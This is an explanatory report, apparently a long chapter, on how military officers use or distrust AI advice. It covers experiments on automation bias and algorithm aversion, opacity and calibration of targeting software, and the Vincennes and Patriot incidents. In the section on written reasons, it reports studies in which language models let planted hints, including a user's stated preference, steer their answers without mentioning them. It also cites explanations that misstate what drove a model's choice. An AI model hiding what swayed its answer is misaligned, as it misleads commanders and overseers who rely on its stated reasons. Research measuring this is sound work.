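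The 18 rejections don't prove algorithm aversion, since the officer might have rejected the same advice from a sergeant. To test whether the source matters, researchers give people identical advice and change only whether it is said to come from a machine or a human. To measure how often people misjudge advice, they record each person's answer before and after the advice, and count how often the person adopts wrong advice or turns down right advice.

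### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) combined both methods in a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds per round. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The survey randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. It also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

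People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more, and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The survey was done in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of its quiz questions about AI correctly, so it is better evidence about beginners than about experts.

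Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to do this task differently from military personnel. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

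In those rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 cases, or 3.9 percent, and the public in 143 of 1,592, or 9 percent. The advice was right in about half of the cases, so these percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people. Among cases with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. These rates still include people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. During practice, the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing. If they did as well in the later rounds, cadets who had the right answer and received wrong advice switched about 11 percent of the time, and the public about 35 percent.

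Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 44 percent of cases for cadets and 45 percent for the public. These figures are doubtful because they seem to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer. They count anyone who received correct advice and didn't switch, and the number of cases is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. Cadets also switched about as often when the advice was attributed to an AI as when it was attributed to a human analyst, which is no sign of aversion to machines.

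The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The cadets were volunteers from a single American academy, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The comparison group, from nine countries, was studied three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

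### Deciding whether to strike

Identifying an aircraft on a survey form is not a life-or-death decision, so other researchers have asked people to decide whether to fire. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people in total. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, each overlaid with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had shown. They then received a robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to launch a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

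The robot agreed or disagreed at random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants' first answers were right 72 percent of the time overall. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their final answers were right 54 percent of the time. They weren't following the robot blindly. If their first answers were equally accurate when it disagreed, the figures imply that they gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In the second experiment, people again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed, and did so slightly more readily for the most humanlike version.

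Holbrook and colleagues say the task doesn't represent how armed forces identify targets. Participants also had no way to check the robot's opinion and got no feedback that might have shown it was useless. The robot had told them it could process imagery but could make mistakes. Someone unsure what a symbol looked like may reasonably consider a second opinion. The experiment shows how much people trust a machine before they know anything about its record, as when an officer uses new software for the first time.

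Soldiers who saw a more realistic system were instead reluctant to rely on it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting aid. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of this aversion, especially when the scenario involved high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. One of the researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but that this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

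Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that scholars repeat the opposite assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom. The warning is fair, and the study's 2,015 military personnel are a more relevant sample than members of the public or a few hundred cadets. But comparing approval rates shows only whether soldiers discount a machine relative to a person. Suppose they approve 60 of 100 strikes when an intelligence officer recommends them and 50 of the same 100 when software does. If 10 of the strikes are mistakes, these totals don't show how many of those 10 the soldiers approved in either case. They may have trusted the software less than the officer and still trusted it too much. Refusing a strike isn't always an error either, since a soldier who turns down one that would kill many civilians may be right. Shereshevsky calls the work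 a single study with clear limitations.

An experiment at the University of New South Wales in Canberra found no clear effect of machine advice in either direction. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. In each 20-second video, a person produced a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had labels of the kind that computer vision software adds, which could be right or wrong. After a first round with 54 cadets, the researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred them for a second round with another 27. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 percent, but the labels still had no statistically significant effect.

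One result is more worrying than the overall average. By the researchers' model, a cadet had only about a 32 percent chance of deciding correctly when a man in military clothing held an unusually shaped camera that looked rather like a weapon, compared with 94 percent when he held a rifle. The cadets would therefore probably have shot about two in three people with the camera, although the researchers also suggest that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. A correct label should have helped in just this kind of case. A companion article published by the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that researchers shouldn't assume that people always give such labels some weight. However, with only 27 cadets in the blurred round, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

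### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement makes sense if people follow advice more when they have less evidence of their own.

| Experiment | What people could check the advice against | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | A 20-second video | No significant effect |
| Kahn and colleagues (cadets) | A partly hidden aircraft, for up to ten seconds | Wrong advice changed roughly 11 percent of right answers |
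| Holbrook and colleagues | A memory of a symbol shown for less than a second | Disagreement changed roughly 53 percent of right answers |

The percentages are rough, and the three groups differed in other ways. But the same pattern appears within Holbrook's experiment. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who changed it. Horowitz and Kahn also found that task difficulty affected how people used advice.

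At the river, an officer can compare the label "tank" with the drone video. To check a summary of 3,000 intercepted messages, or an estimated 0.63 probability that the enemy will attack, the officer would have to redo the work. If this explanation is right, officers will tend to ignore advice about things they can see and defer to advice about things they can't, regardless of which is more accurate.

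High stakes alone may not explain why the Israeli soldiers were averse to relying on software, because Holbrook's participants also made simulated decisions about killing and still deferred to the robot. Whether the machine advises firing or holding fire may matter more. Holbrook's participants were less likely to change their minds if they had first judged a target to be civilian than if they had judged it to be an enemy, and the Israeli soldiers were most reluctant to rely on software when many civilians might die. Both groups seemed to want better evidence for killing than for holding fire, so an officer might immediately accept a machine's advice to hold fire but question its advice to fire.

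Time pressure may also have affected the results. Some Australian cadets found the clips slow and felt no urgency, and the researchers suspect this made them rely less on the labels. A battalion under attack might behave more like the people who had seven seconds.

West Point cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the survey described the AI adviser as extensively tested, while comparable members of the public changed theirs about as often under either description. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser's advice was no more accurate than the rest. An army that overstates how well it has tested a product could therefore mislead its most careful officers more than its careless ones.

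### Months of routine use

These experiments lasted minutes. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and about half of its advice was wrong. Software in army service should be wrong far less often, perhaps once in 50 recommendations, and an officer may use it for hundreds of decisions a day. Like Mackworth's radar operators, that officer would be watching for a rare event. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system could therefore pass a short trial with alert volunteers, yet officers could be approving its advice carelessly six months later.

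The aircraft surveys also couldn't measure errors of omission, such as missing an enemy aircraft that the AI had failed to mention, because participants could change their answer only after receiving advice.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US cadets who worked for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. At the end, they faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer when the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. When the same assistant then recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

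Three months of teamwork hadn't made the cadets averse to a robot. But the researchers measured the robot's influence only at the end, so they can't tell whether it had grown or shrunk. They also couldn't count errors, because the dilemma had no correct answer. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds even without it.

Long use might also affect people's judgment when they work without the software. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a civilian laboratory study, people who had sorted examples with the help of a biased AI kept making its errors after the help ended. This would be a serious problem for an army, because headquarters count on officers to take over when jamming cuts off the software. Nobody seems to have tested for this effect in a military staff after a year with a targeting system.

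Asking officers how much they trust AI is easier than testing how they use it, but the answers describe attitudes rather than behaviour. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They expressed more trust in AI for strategic decisions if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left some control to humans and came under international oversight. An officer with these reasonable preferences may still accept a machine's advice too readily when tired. In the blurred round of the Australian study, cadets said that wrong labels had harmed their decision 45 percent of the time, yet their actual choices showed no significant effect.

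Orders and workload also matter. Kahn and colleagues point out that a headquarters might instruct its staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who obeys isn't showing automation bias, even if this leads to a strike on the wrong target. The targeting officer who described his work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." may have been careless, following instructions or looking at a run of correct labels. Only a record of what he would have decided alone and what the targets turned out to be could show which.

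### What reduces the errors

Armies mention training more than any other remedy. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the West Point result as evidence for it. Horowitz told the outlet that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", but added that the cadets are probably not representative of the average military today. His caution is better justified than the headline, because nobody assigned some cadets to a course and others to none, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

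Their own statistics also weaken the simplest version of the argument, because people's knowledge and experience of AI didn't significantly predict automation bias after accounting for whether they were at West Point. Something else about the cadets may be responsible, such as practice in making decisions or a stronger reason to take the task seriously. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a one-day introduction to AI could take officers from ignorance to overconfidence. An army could easily test this directly. It could give half of a battalion's officers the course, compare how often each half follows planted errors, and then give the other half the same course.

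A second remedy is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is easy to do but clearly not sufficient, because Holbrook's participants did it and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. None of these experiments compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice at once, so they can't show whether the step helps at all. The more certain benefit is that the record shows where the officer and the software disagree.

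Suppose the officer alone would be right about 80 of the 100 vehicles, the software would be right about 90, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 74 vehicles and be right about 72 of them. Of the 26 on which they disagree, the software will be right about 18 and the officer about 8. If a second look always settled these disagreements correctly, the pair would be right about 98 vehicles, because reviewing disagreements can't catch the two that both got wrong. The pair will beat the software alone only if the second look settles more than 18 of the 26 correctly, or about 70 percent. Officers who always stick to their own first answer will be right about only 80 vehicles.

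This leads to forced review, in which the program makes an officer examine other explanations or plans before accepting its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. That is the best support for any of these remedies, but Romeo and Conti cover work with AI in general, not officers in combat. Forced review also takes time, so a headquarters whose reviewers have little more than a minute per recommendation would have to reserve it for disagreements and for strikes that might kill civilians.

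It could also push officers too far towards rejection. If it reduced the wrong answers accepted in the first example from 5 to 2 but raised the right answers rejected from 18 to 25, the pair would be right 73 times instead of 77. This would still look like a success in a test that counts only automation bias. A related remedy is to add more information to the display. This removed the gap between human and machine advice in the Israeli experiments, though the effect of explanations depends a lot on what they contain.

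Feedback about errors should in principle correct both kinds of mistake, but people can overreact to it. Many of the Australian cadets reported that they stopped trusting the remaining labels after noticing the first wrong one. A system that is right 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of making at least one error in its first ten answers, so officers who give up on a system after one error will often reject a good one. A running record, such as "right in 46 of the last 50 daylight sightings, 11 of the last 20 at night", would give them a better basis for deciding when to rely on the system.

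When an officer approves a recommended strike on a vehicle, a drone may show afterwards what the target was, but if the officer rejects the strike, the vehicle drives away and often nobody learns whether the software was right. Feedback from real operations will therefore reveal some cases of automation bias but very few of aversion, which could make officers more suspicious of the software than its record justifies.

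Old cases with known answers could fill that gap. A headquarters could mix them into training sessions on the same screens and deliberately include wrong recommendations. Estimating how often officers accept wrong advice, with a standard error of about five percentage points, takes roughly 100 wrong recommendations. A system that is right 90 percent of the time would need about 1,000 decisions to produce that many, and someone would have to work out the right answer each time. A unit with prepared cases could test officers on 100 wrong recommendations in a few afternoons, although officers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would in a real operation.

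## Can a commander tell why the system recommends something?

Tests on prepared cases can show how often a system is right, but in battle a commander has to judge one recommendation at a time. Suppose the software at the river advises moving the reserve company from the northern approach to the eastern road. The reason may be a new sighting of tanks in the east, or just a lack of recent drone images of the north. If the commander can't find out which, the system is opaque.

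### Four kinds of opacity

The best-known kind of opacity comes from a neural network's internal computation. A network turns the pixels of a drone image into the label "tank" using millions of learned numbers, few of which correspond to anything an officer would recognise. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross, adds that such a system may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs, so it can be unclear why it produced a particular output.

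The software may also draw on data that the commander can't see. Holland Michel points out that if a sensor can't detect hidden objects, their absence from its data doesn't prove they aren't there. Merging several imperfect sources can increase total uncertainty, even though the resulting map looks tidier than any single source.

Weights and constraints can be just as hard to see. Holland Michel gives the example of a planning tool set to prioritise speed over reducing the risk to civilians in a place where civilian risk should come first. A setting may also leave out a relevant factor. Before a 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory at Hawijah in Iraq, the estimating tool predicted low collateral damage. According to a US investigation of another strike that year, the estimating method didn't include secondary explosions, an obvious danger at a bomb factory.

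Sometimes a person knows why a system recommends something but won't or can't share the reason. A supplier may treat its ranking method as a trade secret, or an intelligence agency may hide the source of a sighting from a battalion. After the 2015 strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, US Central Command published its investigation but redacted details of an aircraft system involved and its limitations. Commanders may still have had access to those details, but the public couldn't check whether the same fault might recur.

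| Source of opacity | What the commander at the river would need to know | Who might be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Which parts of the image led to the label "tank", and whether wet trees could produce the same score | Perhaps nobody, though tests on similar images would help |
| Unseen data | When a drone last covered the northern approach | Staff who manage the data feeds |
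| Hidden weights and constraints | How much the planner values speed compared with an intact bridge | Whoever configured the planner |
| Secrecy or vendor ownership | Where the eastern sighting came from, and how the supplier tested its ranking method | The agency or company, if it agrees or a contract requires it |

An army can do a lot about the last three by showing how old its data is, displaying the weights and requiring access in its contracts. A network's computation is harder to make understandable. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between systems that nobody can understand, even in principle, and systems that the user lacks the skills to understand. A list of 40 weights that is clear to the analyst who wrote it may be useless to a captain under fire.

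Explaining each part may not be enough either. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that when a system has several layers, such as a neural network feeding a set of rules, each layer and their combination need to be transparent. The reserve company's move might depend on a detector, a map and a planner that all work as intended, but the planner may treat "no vehicle detected" as "no vehicle there".

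### What an explanation can contain

A rule-based system can show the rules and facts it used. For a neural network, designers have to approximate the reasons for its output. The 2025 survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* lists three common approaches: scores for the importance of each input, saliency maps that highlight the influential parts of an image, and examples.

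One way to make a saliency map is to cover small patches of the image one at a time and rerun the network for each. If the score for "tank" drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when a patch covers the turret, the turret matters. If it drops only when a patch covers the muddy road, the network may have learned to associate tanks with muddy roads, and the officer has good reason to doubt the label. However, the method can miss a feature when another would be enough for the label. If either the turret or the tracks would be enough, covering only one will change the score little, and neither will stand out on the map.

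Counterfactual explanations state what change would alter the result. In the earlier comparison, with the first set of weights, plan A takes ten minutes and leads plan B by 6.8 to 6.2. The program can recalculate and report that plan B ranks first if plan A takes more than 20 minutes. An officer who has just driven that road can judge whether 20 minutes is likely without knowing anything about weighted scores. The explanation is accurate because the program that ranked the plans also recalculated the ranking. It is still incomplete, since a five-minute delay combined with slightly higher losses might also put plan B first.

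Language models can also write counterfactuals, but these may be untested. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit their input in a way that would change their own decision. Larger models' edits changed the decision more often. Prompting the models to base their edits on a rationale produced smaller edits that looked more like a person's reasons but were less likely to reverse the decision. A headquarters can check a counterfactual by feeding the edited order back into the system and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

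### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is the easiest explanation to display, but its meaning depends on calibration. A system is well calibrated if its recommendations with a score of 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. Suppose the battalion's records contain 100 vehicles that the software labelled "enemy" with 90 percent confidence, and only 72 were. A commander who approves 40 strikes at that score would expect about four mistakes but get about eleven. If the error is stable, a programmer can correct it by displaying 72 instead of 90.

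A system can be calibrated on average but wrong in particular conditions. Suppose that 90 of the 100 labels were right after all, including 58 of 60 by day but only 32 of 40 by night. The overall figure matches the score, but a "90 percent" label at night is only 80 percent likely to be right. A well-calibrated system can also be uninformative. If 60 percent of vehicles on the eastern road belong to the enemy, a program that displays "60 percent" for every vehicle is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

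Confidence figures written by a language model need particular care. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current consensus that these models' calibration is inconsistent. A commander who reads "I am 85 percent confident" in a generated plan therefore can't tell how far to trust that figure until somebody has compared many such statements with results.

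Even well-calibrated scores can mislead if the screen shows only one of them. The advice to move the reserve company might depend on five steps:

- The vehicles are tanks (0.9).
- Their position is correct (0.95).
- They are part of an attack from the east (0.8).
- The company can arrive in time (0.9).
- The software has read the order correctly (0.9).

If the errors are independent, the probability that all five steps are right is about 0.55. They may not be, because fog could spoil both the label and the position. Either way, the probability must lie between 0.45 and 0.8. It differs slightly from the probability that the advice is good, since moving the company might still be sensible if the "tanks" are armoured personnel carriers. But an officer who sees only the 0.9 for the travel time will be much too confident.

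Separate scores also show where checking would help most. If another drone flight raises the third figure from 0.8 to 0.95, the total rises to 0.66. Confirming the vehicles' position with certainty would raise it only to 0.58. If a program merges everything into one recommendation, the user can't choose between checks in this way and, as Holland Michel puts it, is left with a single judgement about whether to rely on the system.

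### Do written reasons match what produced the answer?

A language model can give fluent reasons for its recommendation. Researchers call these reasons faithful if they reflect what produced the answer. Many recent models also write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four ways to test whether that reasoning is faithful: ask for an answer without it, insert a mistake into it, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the model gives the same answer after the reasoning has been deleted or spoiled, it probably didn't need the reasoning.

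Another test plants a hint in the question, such as a suggestion that the user favours one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Their rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Hints about the user's opinion were mentioned 53.9 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates for any type of hint.

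These figures depend partly on how researchers score the answers. Young reports that three scoring methods, applied to the same cases, gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation may be that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a headquarters that keeps only the final answer will lose much of the evidence.

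At the river, the hint might be the commander's remark that plan A looks promising. The model could then recommend plan A and justify it entirely by terrain and timing. Every sentence of that justification might be true, yet the commander would mistake a repetition of their own view for an independent opinion. To check for this, the staff could run the same request without the remark and compare the two recommendations.

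It is also hard to tell from a model's written reasoning which steps affected its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small models solve mathematics problems. At each step of the reasoning, they restarted the model 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, two sentences in which the model checked for errors looked almost equally important. The first made no difference, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models that read the reasoning were poor at picking out the important steps. Results from small models doing mathematics may not carry over to military planning. But a plan has no answer key, so its important steps should be harder to identify.

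There is better news in a study that asked whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure of success is

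(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of predictions about a model's answers from 70 to 79 percent, it has delivered 9 of a possible 30 points, which is a score of 30 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations worked slightly better than those other models wrote for the same answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped human readers predict answers.

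But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested were highly misleading: all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. If the rates carried over to military plans, a commander who receives 20 written justifications in a day could expect one to three to be this misleading.

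The written case for a plan can still be useful as an argument. A staff officer can check the distance and the vehicles to test a claim that the company can reach the road in 20 minutes, whether or not that claim influenced the model. But even if every claim is correct, something else may have influenced the choice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models may fabricate justifications. The risk is greater if an optimiser chose the plan and a language model wrote the reasons afterwards without access to the weights.

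*Position* (2026) describes testing a stated reason by changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes. If the model's stated reason for plan A is that only one road can carry tanks, the staff can add a second such road to the description and run the model again. It might still choose plan A for another good reason, so one run isn't conclusive. If it keeps choosing plan A whatever the staff changes, the stated reasons explain very little of its choice.

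### Do explanations improve decisions?

Faithful or not, an explanation has to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 online volunteers. The lead researcher works at the US Army's research laboratory, but the volunteers did civilian tasks, predicting whether a student would pass a course or a person earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. Some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

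None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People who read the neutral ones followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase seems to have come from cases in which the AI was wrong. People can follow an AI more often without becoming more accurate. If explanations persuade them to follow two more right predictions and two more wrong ones, they will be correct as often as before. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, which would be a disadvantage in a headquarters under attack.

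*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose. They had learned that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so many would have done better to follow it. The reported statistics imply that the study had only about 27 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

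Other experiments have been more encouraging. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when shown how uncertain each prediction was, and a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival in which explanations helped. The results may differ because some explanations give people something to check, while others only give them a reason to agree. The extra detail that closed the gap between human and machine advice in the Israeli experiments could have done either.

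*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) doubts that technical explanations can solve the problem, because a system that explains itself can be just as opaque as one that doesn't. It proposes building trust through training and use instead. One good precedent is the catapult launch of US Navy F/A-18s, during which pilots keep their hands off the control stick because manual corrections make a crash more likely (Kahn, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, 2025). The computer has performed this narrow task so many times that the pilot doesn't need a reason for each movement of the controls. A battalion's plan for a particular river has no such record, so the commander has more need of reasons.

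### Human staff are opaque too

Defenders of these systems can reply that commanders have never been able to observe an intelligence officer's reasoning directly either. People also misdescribe their own thinking, as Klein's fire commanders did when they insisted that they never made decisions. An army that rejected all advice whose origin it couldn't fully trace would have to reject its own staff's advice too.

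That is a good argument against demanding complete transparency, but officers and software still differ as advisers. A commander can ask an officer what they saw and what would change their mind, and the officer can admit to guessing or go and look. A language model will also answer questions, but its answers may be new text with little connection to the original recommendation. Software does have one clear advantage, which is that the staff can run it again with a single fact changed, whereas an officer can't forget a report.

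An army can also train its officers and learn their habits. After a few months, a commander knows which captain exaggerates and which never mentions doubts. Records of a system's errors could help a commander learn its weaknesses in the same way, and CSET recommends that units document both software flaws and user mistakes. But officers' habits usually change slowly, whereas a software update can make such records obsolete overnight.

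Officers are responsible for their advice, which gives them a reason to check it but can also give them a reason to hide mistakes. Software has no such motives, so the pressure to be careful has to fall on the people who choose, configure and use it. Kahn expects armed forces to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems much as they do when ships run aground. That will be difficult if the commander had no access to the setting that caused the error.

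The most important difference between officers and software may be the pattern of their errors. Suppose ten battalions each face the same new type of decoy, which has a 20 percent chance of fooling an officer and a 20 percent chance of fooling the software. On average, two battalions will be fooled in either case. If the officers judge independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If every battalion uses the same software and sees the same kind of image, the chance is close to one in five. If all ten are fooled, their reports will agree, so headquarters will have no warning.

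Real officers are less independent than this. They attend the same schools and read the same manuals, and Moltke deliberately chose officers who would think alike. Software is also easier to correct in one respect, since a single update can fix the fault in all ten battalions. But until somebody notices the fault, an enemy who finds a decoy that works can use it along the whole front.

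## What has combat use shown?

Armed forces keep most of their combat records secret and usually investigate only disasters, so evidence from war is patchier than evidence from experiments. Official inquiries examined two air-defence cases, the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot missile in 2003. Accounts of Gaza and Iran involve far more targets but come mainly from anonymous sources. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Army and Navy air-defence incidents as one of its three case studies, alongside accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and airliners. Not all of these incidents involved too much trust in a machine.

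### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official American inquiry, had recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, so he could compare its data with what the crew reported.

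According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily along a civilian air route until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet. It was sending a civilian transponder code. But sailors in the ship's control room reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives a likely reason for the wrong code. An operator had aimed the device that reads transponders at the airport and left it there for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Fogarty found nothing in the data to support the reported descent, which he attributed to stress and to sailors unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected.

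The display made this mistake easier to make. The large screens didn't show altitude, so to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking for a way to show this on the large screens.

Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and code correctly, but it didn't label the aircraft an airliner. The crew labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore go slightly too far when they say the crew rejected a correct identification. The sailors misread correct measurements, and a better display might have helped them more than greater trust in the machine.

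Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew broadcast warnings, mostly on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment and judged that it was not a threat. Sides was not in the gun battle, so the comparison suggests that the pressure on Rogers's crew did more harm than any lack of data.

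The cause of the reported descent is still partly disputed. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system kept one of them. Some later analysts believe that the discarded number was then assigned to an American aircraft that was descending. An officer who asked about the old number would have received correct data about that aircraft instead of the airliner. The report would then be partly due to the system's design, whereas Fogarty's explanation attributes it more to the crew's state of mind.

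### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews made the opposite mistake by accepting wrong classifications from their software. The Patriot system tracks objects in the air, classifies them by how they fly and can engage them automatically. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

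The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the screen showed it heading for the battery. The crew checked for a friendly transponder signal and received none, probably because the aircraft's transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concludes that the crew followed their rules for self-defence.

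The inquiry board attributed much of the fault to the software's criteria, missing equipment and the crew's training. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, so they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

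On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had kept launchers on standby since the Tornado's loss to prevent another accidental engagement. When an incoming missile appeared on the screen, headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they were ready, without a separate order to fire. By this account, the officers thought they were keeping a human in the loop, but the settings had left the human on the loop, able to stop a launch but not required to approve it.

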